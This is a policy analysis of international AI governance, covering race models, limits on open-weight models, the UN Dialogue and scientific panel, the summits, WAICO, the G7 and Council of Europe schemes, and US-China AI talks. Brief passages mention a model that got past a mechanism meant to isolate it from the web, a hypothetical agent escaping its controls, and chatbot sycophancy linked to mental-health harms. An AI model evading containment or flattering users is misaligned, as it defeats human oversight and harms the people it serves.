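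Even an agreement between two parties can fail if neither can see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, and it would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and self-interest can lead both firms to slow down without government involvement. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

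Armstrong and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion, finding that a race was safest when nobody knew anything about capabilities. The results differ largely because their teams choose a safety level only once, so a leader can use information only to see how close its nearest rival is. In the newer model, firms can change course during the race, so they can use the same information to check whether a rival has slowed down. Real developers make safety decisions continually, so the newer model is probably the better guide here.

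Trust matters as well as observation. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both keep going until disaster strikes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in human players, who responded to their opponent's last move and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

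Racing also encourages secrecy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so rivals may find it hardest to check on each other when they most need to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

### What the winners might do

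Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a success if the winner's AI works safely, even if a government or company uses it to dominate everyone else. Their measure of enmity covers only part of this problem, because it reflects how much the losing teams mind another team winning and leaves out people who are not in the race. When they recommend encouraging teams to merge, they don't consider what a merged team could do with its power. Neither does Gan, nor do Fudenberg and Koh, because the catastrophes in their models are accidents and losses of control that hurt the developers themselves.

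Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the United States could have used its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to establish lasting dominance, but did not. They see no reason to assume that whoever develops transformative AI (AI that rapidly and irreversibly changes some part of society or the economy) will show the same restraint. Other countries have the most to fear from such dominance, and a small group of leaders is badly placed to reassure them, because its members are the ones likely to gain it.

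### Keeping dangerous AI inside the group

The same paper examines whether a few powers could keep advanced AI to themselves, on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under such a regime, the members would stop the technology from spreading, agree among themselves on how to use it, and compensate everyone else. For AI, compensation could include letting people in other countries use a model over the internet without receiving its parameters.

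Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this easier than other kinds of international control. Export restrictions do not need the consent of the countries they affect. Inspectors can track goods crossing borders instead of monitoring each member's laboratories. Powerful states tend to like an arrangement that preserves their lead. A single violation also matters less, since the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

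But all regimes of this kind face three obstacles. Excluded countries resent the burden, and the members' own companies want to sell to those countries, so both try to weaken the restrictions. Powerful states ignore violations by friendly countries. Monitoring is difficult, and probably more so for AI than for nuclear material, though chips may be an exception.

For AI, they argue, success may depend on three questions that nobody can answer yet:

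- Can other countries enjoy the benefits of advanced AI without getting the technology or its riskiest inputs? If ordinary businesses everywhere need the same chips, restricting them will be difficult or impossible.
- Will AI make it easy to cause destruction on a scale that no defence can prevent? If so, keeping it in few hands becomes much more important.
- Will the temptation to take risks fade as the technology improves? Once the nuclear powers could be sure of retaliating, an extra warhead was worth little to them. If each advance in AI brings another large reward, the members will go on racing one another after they have shut everyone else out.

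On the third question, this proposal differs from the race models, in which the benefit comes from the leaders restraining themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers did sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but nuclear weapons were a better substitute, the treaty had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. History therefore gives more reason to expect a small group to keep others out than to limit its own members.

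Partial exclusion can also backfire. A country that has some computing power but less than its rivals may skip safety work to catch up, much as the players in the experiment did.

### How long a lead lasts

A small group can contain a dangerous capability only until somebody outside the group acquires it. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them. Researchers estimate this delay by checking how much earlier a closed model, whose parameters are private, first matched an open-weight model's test score.

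Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier use different measures. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used indices that combine many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examines cyber capabilities, as does a British government institute's analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

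| What the tests cover | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Length of task | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
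| Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The shorter figures probably understate the followers' lag a little, since developers can tune a model to public tests. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the public is further behind the leading companies' internal models than these figures indicate. The lag on cyber capabilities, which a small group would particularly want to contain, looks somewhat longer than the general lag.

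Even so, half a year is a short time in diplomacy. If the leading companies all restricted a dangerous capability in their models, the public might still be able to download a model with that capability a few months later. Users could also remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, as Ball notes.

The group's membership therefore matters a great deal. The two leading open-weight models in these comparisons, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the best closed models. An agreement that bound both the United States and China could cover all three developers, but the G7 could not stop the Chinese companies from publishing their models.

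Developers who are further behind will also reach any level of capability in time. Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. At that rate, something that costs $1 billion now would cost $10 million in two years, which many governments and companies could afford. Many of them may want to try. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

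Meanwhile the leaders move on to new capabilities, so a small group might always be able to manage the newest dangers for a while but would gradually lose control of the older ones. For some tools there may be no delay. Adan's example is AI that helps design biological agents, which needs so little compute that the resources to build harmful versions may already be available in many countries.

### Rules that spread, and groups that compete

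Adan accepts that rules can spread from a small group to other countries. Governments elsewhere imitated the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and a plan for a minimum tax on companies began in the OECD and the G20 and expanded to more than 130 countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that shared standards among a few countries could be "stepping stones" to a broader regime, though countries without advanced AI might miss the crucial decisions made before then.

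She worries that countries left out of one group will join another. In 2023 China was already building ties with poorer countries through its Belt and Road programme and had announced an AI study group within BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. It has since promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. China would have had reasons to seek partners even if Western governments had invited everyone, and a country can belong to several groups. But excluded countries have an alternative, so the leaders cannot count on them to adopt their decisions.

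Rules on frontier safety may also be harder to spread than rules on privacy. A foreign company that follows EU privacy law gets access to European customers, while a country that has just acquired a dangerous AI capability gets no similar reward for limiting it. The countries asking it to do so would also have already benefited from being first.

### Who should have a say

People who live with the consequences of a decision seem entitled to some say in it. A system released in one country can spread misinformation in any other, as Adan points out, so a rule written only by its home country affects people who had no part in making it. Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023) report in *Minding the AI Power Gap* that countries with 1.3 billion people hosted most of the discussion about regulating AI, while the 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries received little attention. They want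 experts from developing countries to have an equal seat, though they accept that powerful states and companies will and should play a leading role.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2022) argue that writers on AI governance focus on good outcomes and tend to neglect how decisions are made. In their view, governance must be at least minimally democratic to be morally legitimate, and much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of that.

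Adding more governments would only partly meet that demand, because seats in international bodies go to governments, and many of the people affected by AI have little influence over their own government. One vote per state would also give a country of a hundred thousand people the same weight as India.

Defenders of a small group can reply that outcomes matter more than procedure. If three governments prevented an engineered pandemic, people everywhere would benefit, and few would mind not having been consulted. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers philosophical support for this reply, arguing that global democracy is not currently feasible and that an international institution can be legitimate without it. Among other things, the institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, avoid serious injustice, and do more good than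 the feasible alternatives. It must also be open enough for outsiders to check and challenge what it does.

The reply works only if the group's decisions are also good for outsiders, and the race models give reason to doubt that they are. Gan's common rule is best for the labs as a group. He points out that it differs from what would be best for society, because it ignores losses to anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group's members would lose 10 by delaying a model, and that the delay would spare them an expected loss of 8 and everyone else a loss of 50. The members would release the model, though delay would be far better overall. Giving outsiders a voice is one way to make their losses count, and making developers pay for the harm they cause is another.

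People also disagree about what a good outcome is. A country with few doctors might accept somewhat more risk to get medical AI sooner, while another might want stricter limits than the developers' own governments do. Rule by a few is easiest to defend when almost everyone fears the same thing, such as an engineered pandemic. It is much harder to defend when the few decide who may buy advanced chips, since the countries they turn away bear much of the burden and had no chance to argue their case.

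## What have forums open to all countries achieved?

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance has given every government a regular place to argue its case on AI since July 2026. The value of such a forum depends on who attends, who influences the wording it produces, what members must then do, and whether anything changes for frontier developers. The same tests apply to the AI summits and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which are broad but not universal. The summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and governments attend by invitation. The organization has members on several continents, but China founded and hosts it.

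### A forum with nothing to sign

The General Assembly set up the Dialogue and a scientific panel by consensus in August 2025. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), schedules the Dialogue once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Dialogue's seven topics include safe systems and open-source software but not military AI. The UN secretariat has to support it from existing resources, and delegates from developing countries depend on voluntary donations for help with travel.

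No government has to sign, vote on or carry out anything at the end of a session. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. A reluctant state therefore cannot veto the text, as it can in bodies that work by consensus, but it also has no reason to feel bound by it.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives lower figures of just over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, and counts more than 60 ministers. By either count, more than twenty of the UN's 193 members did not take part. Attendance was still far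 broader than in the seven processes that the UN's advisory body examined in 2024. At that time, 118 states had joined none of them.

Countries sent representatives of different ranks. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Speaking for the European Union, the European Commission's head of digital policy called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

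### Agreement on access, disagreement on rights

Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The most likely explanation is that most governments represent countries with few AI chips and no frontier developer, so their most immediate problem is getting access to the technology.

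The speeches in Geneva followed the same pattern. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI, and the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments. The speakers were divided on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states promoting cooperation on capacity-building.

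The split was not simply between rich and poor countries, since Japan is a rich democracy and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. Leaving a subject out of a short speech is also weak evidence of opposition to it, especially for Japan, which has endorsed OECD principles that refer to human rights. The Group of 77's omission probably means more, because a joint statement contains what the members could agree on.

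The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries build capacity and do not merely get access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
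- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and in particular the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

Human rights are on this list even though some large groups had not brought them up. The co-chairs could include them because no government had to approve the wording. The reference to children probably helped too, since few governments would object to protecting children.

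Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of these bans is among the four areas of agreement. Universal forums can produce tougher wording. In UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, 193 states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But the recommendation is not binding, and some of the governments that adopted it still use AI for mass surveillance.

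The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments and get them to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments will then have to accept the wording themselves, and the disagreement over human rights may return. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says any universal process will have difficulty getting beyond the lowest common denominator.

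The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue it when reviewing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members promised to create the Dialogue. Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, while the scientific panel's members serve for three years.

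### A scientific panel without recommendations

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research and does none of its own. Each year it must produce a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year.

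The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States insisted on a vote. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about seventy states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a state-owned bank.

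If the Assembly had needed consensus, the American objection alone would have stopped the appointments. A majority vote let the panel start work, but it lacks the support of the country with about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The panel cannot compel companies to give it information, so what it learns about unreleased models will depend partly on American firms, whose government considers the panel illegitimate.

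The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) presented its preliminary report in Geneva. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy. Among its findings, as Tanner and colleagues summarise them:

- The length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.
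- Severe mental health harms have links to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users.
- The AI divide between countries comes from differences in the ability to influence how AI develops, and not only from differences in access.
- Governments need evidence in order to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel. They called the report a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Such a baseline is most useful to a ministry with two or three AI specialists and no safety institute of its own. Resolution 79/325 gives governments no power to edit the report, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish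 findings that some governments dislike, but governments may find it easier to ignore a text they never approved. During the February debate, the United Kingdom asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement, because trust in the panel would depend on them.

A narrower body produced its first report faster than the UN panel did. In November 2023, the countries at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chairs. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The series had an interim report six months after it was commissioned, while the UN panel's preliminary report came 22 months after UN members decided to create the panel in September 2024.

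The universal body took almost four times as long as its narrower counterpart. Its 40 members, from around the world, finished their report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Nearly all the rest of the time went on negotiating the panel's rules and choosing its members. Most of that work won't need to be repeated, so the next report will show whether the panel can now work about as fast as the narrower body.

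### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summits are the closest thing in AI diplomacy to a test of what happens when a group grows. The number of governments and organisations endorsing the main text roughly tripled in just over two years.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What they agreed to do | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify the risks of frontier AI together and develop policies to manage them | None |
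| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Work on shared thresholds for severe risk | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | No major AI power |

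The summit statements focused less on frontier risks as the number of signatories grew. The signatories at Bletchley Park warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul, with almost the same number of signatories, ministers went further and agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris statement covered jobs, energy use and the digital divide but contained little on catastrophic risk. In New Delhi, participants emphasized spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary schemes for sharing tools and knowledge.

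This change may reflect a trade-off between breadth and depth, but four summits are too few to show how much of it came from the extra members, because there are at least three other possible explanations. Each host set the agenda. Britain focused on safety, France wanted to attract investment and promote AI in the public interest, and India wanted development to come first. Donald Trump had also returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, with a policy hostile to international regulation. And the public alarm that followed ChatGPT's release had faded.

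The refusals to sign do not fit the trade-off well. China declined to sign in Seoul, when the group was small. The United States refused to sign in Paris, where about sixty others did and Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, but for a nearly opposite reason. It complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later, the United States and Britain both endorsed a text with many more supporters.

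Endorsing the declaration committed governments to little. The United States endorsed it even though the leader of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

Frontier developers made their most specific promises in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In New Delhi, the companies added milder promises to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The Seoul promises were voluntary, and the companies made them directly rather than through their governments. A summit with far fewer or far more countries might have produced the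 same promises if the right companies had attended.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

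AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia were among them. Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

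No Western country signed, so the United States, home to most frontier developers, is absent. Some experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues also remarked on how few African countries had joined the organisation. That seems too dismissive, since African countries made up a third of the original signatories, though most of Africa's 54 states were not among them. Many governments have preferred to wait. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the conference that followed the signing, far more than had signed.

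Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, work by "extensive consultation", and promote beneficial, safe and fair AI. The RCC, an association of mainly ex-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. These are aims and services rather than duties. The experts in the Brookings discussion saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments.

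China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The other signatories have expressed support, but they take on few if any obligations until they ratify.

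China has more influence over WAICO than any other member. It proposed the organisation, provides the headquarters and is the only member with leading frontier developers. Whether the other members have real influence will depend on the voting rules, who pays and who runs the secretariat. An organisation with a dominant founder can still be effective. The United States dominated the early GATT, and that agreement increased trade. But the GATT's members exchanged tariff cuts that each could check, while WAICO's members have so far exchanged only statements of intent.

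Countries that join WAICO may still gain from it. The same experts suggested that China has helped other countries build capacity mainly by releasing open-weight models rather than through diplomacy. A ministry in Togo or Laos can download such a model whether or not its government has joined WAICO. Membership might add training, cheaper computing power or a say in technical standards, but it places no reported limits on what Chinese developers may build or publish.

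Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital governance at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, worries that WAICO and American-led initiatives together put pressure on weaker states to choose a bloc. He considers the UN the only venue that states can join without first choosing a side. The danger is real, but Kazakhstan, for one, has avoided the choice. It signed the WAICO agreement in July, a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. A middle-sized state may benefit more from belonging to both groups than from siding with one, at least while neither requires much of its members.

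### Has attendance brought influence?

Developing countries were still complaining that they had too little say when leaders met at the UN in September 2026. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told a Security Council session on AI that these countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News, says she also objected to their receiving standards they had too little part in shaping. Guterres argued that developing countries should have an equal voice on AI, as on climate change.

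Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the session, noted that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier. At the Security Council, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to cooperate, while President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax". Two-thirds of UN members now raise the subject, so a lack of interest no longer explains why countries have not reached agreement.

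Developing countries have gained some influence over the agenda. Access and capacity-building were minor themes at Bletchley Park, but by 2026 they were central in New Delhi and came first in the co-chairs' account of Geneva. Wagner's complaint is about the standards and rules themselves, to which the universal forums have contributed little. Neither the Dialogue nor the summits have written a binding rule, and Geneva has not led the standards bodies and national governments that do write such rules to give developing countries more votes.

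The benefits are hard to measure. At the Geneva session, UN agencies presented an enlarged online guide to their own AI work, which lists more than 1,000 initiatives, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the session. A UNESCO official said this year's data on capacity-building covered 623 initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one agency. Tools and research far outnumbered training, although training was growing. The guide may help a government find assistance, but it doesn't create any, and most of the projects would have existed without the Dialogue.

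Developing countries now meet AI companies more often. A commission that the ITU launched in July brings the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It has chosen to focus on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a sensible priority for many of its members, and it is easy for the companies to support because they would gain customers without having to change how they train or test models.

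The New York session will be a better measure of influence than the numbers in Geneva were. Governments there will negotiate a text that all of them must accept, with the United States opposed to the whole exercise and China asking for capacity-building to come first. If the common understandings include something either country would rather leave out, such as a reference to testing frontier models or a duty to respect human rights, the other states will have influenced the text. If the text only expands on the co-chairs' four points, the complaints of September 2026 will still be justified.

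## What have small groups of states and companies achieved?

Small groups are supposed to achieve what the UN Dialogue cannot, because seven rich democracies, two rival powers or six companies might agree on real duties, and agree sooner. The tests for these groups are the same as for the universal forums: who attends, who influences the text, what members must do, and whether anything changes for frontier developers.

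### Company reports under the G7's code

In October 2023, only five months after launching the Hiroshima AI Process, G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the code's 11 actions into a standard set of questions about how a company assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information. The OECD publishes the answers but does not endorse or certify them, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The scheme opened in February 2025, sixteen months after the G7 agreed on the code.

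G7 governments had the most influence on the Hiroshima Process. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, a G7 working group oversaw the draft, with help from the OECD and experts across G7 countries, and 20 organisations from ten countries then tested it. Other states can join a Friends Group, which adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026. But the G7 set up that group after finishing the code, so its members had no say in the text.

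Some of the most important companies take part. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in the first round of reporting, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists thirteen companies that promised to report, seven Japanese and six American. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on that list.

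The first round produced 25 reports. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP, still put the number of reporting organisations at 25 in May 2026, so the scheme seems to have stopped growing after its first round. Later that month, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version aimed mainly at small and medium-sized firms. This may bring in more companies, but it adds no expectations for frontier developers.

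The reports are also hard to compare, although comparison was their intended purpose. Observatorio Global, a Mexican university publication, notes that some organisations described particular models while others described company-wide practices, and some marked questions as "not applicable". Participants said that reporting had made responsibilities inside their organisations clearer. If so, the scheme has a little depth, but the only evidence comes from the companies themselves.

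### Institutes that compare their tests

Several governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI, and in November 2024 these institutes formed a network. AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China and India are not members.

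At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. Dropping the word fits American policy, which had moved away from talk of safety, but the new name also describes the institutes' joint work fairly well.

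Their main recent product is NAAIMES's best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. In an automated evaluation, software gives a model many tasks and scores the results, often with the help of a second model. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model if they word the tasks differently or if one allows more attempts, so the guide starts with how to define a test's purpose and choose a test. A reluctant member can do little harm to this kind of work, as with a shared format for accident reports.

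The American institute has a strong position in the network. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it, wrote that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Members do not have to follow the guide, and the network cannot demand access to a model. Developers may notice the network's work only when a national institute that already has access runs a better test.

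### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. It requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Companies, academics and civil society groups contributed as observers. No African government took part, and neither did China or India. Any country can apply to join once the treaty is in force, but it cannot change the text.

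Ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, signed the treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024, according to Eunews (2024). By June 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. The treaty takes effect only about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but this does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state.

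Canada, Japan, Israel and Iceland were among the signatories that had not ratified the treaty by the end of June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The database listed no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU, which suggests that too few others had ratified to bring it into force. US ratification looks unlikely while the administration rejects international governance of AI.

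Even in force, the convention would leave frontier developers largely alone, for three reasons:

- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope altogether.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training of frontier models falls under this exemption.
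- Each party decides how to deal with private companies. It can apply the convention's own obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", the option that Ukraine chose, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

The last of these was a compromise reached during the negotiations. The American government wanted the treaty to cover companies only where a country chose to include them, while the European Commission wanted them covered. The compromise allowed both to sign. It illustrates Gilligan's point that members of an agreement can accept different levels of obligation. It also shows the risk of this approach, since the country with most of the frontier developers could choose a very low level. The treaty changes little for European companies, because the EU's AI Act already binds them.

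### What the United States and China wrote down

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

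China and the United States each published a list of results. On AI, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a further exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet lists the same three items and adds that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI throughout.

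A channel for reporting AI incidents between the US and China could be useful. If an AI agent from an American laboratory escaped its controls and disrupted a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government unless somebody explained quickly. Something similar has already happened within the United States. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). A channel would prevent misunderstandings only if officials used it, but neither government has defined an incident, and it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

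The American side also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but the analysts it consulted valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

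The results of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, are much less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control".

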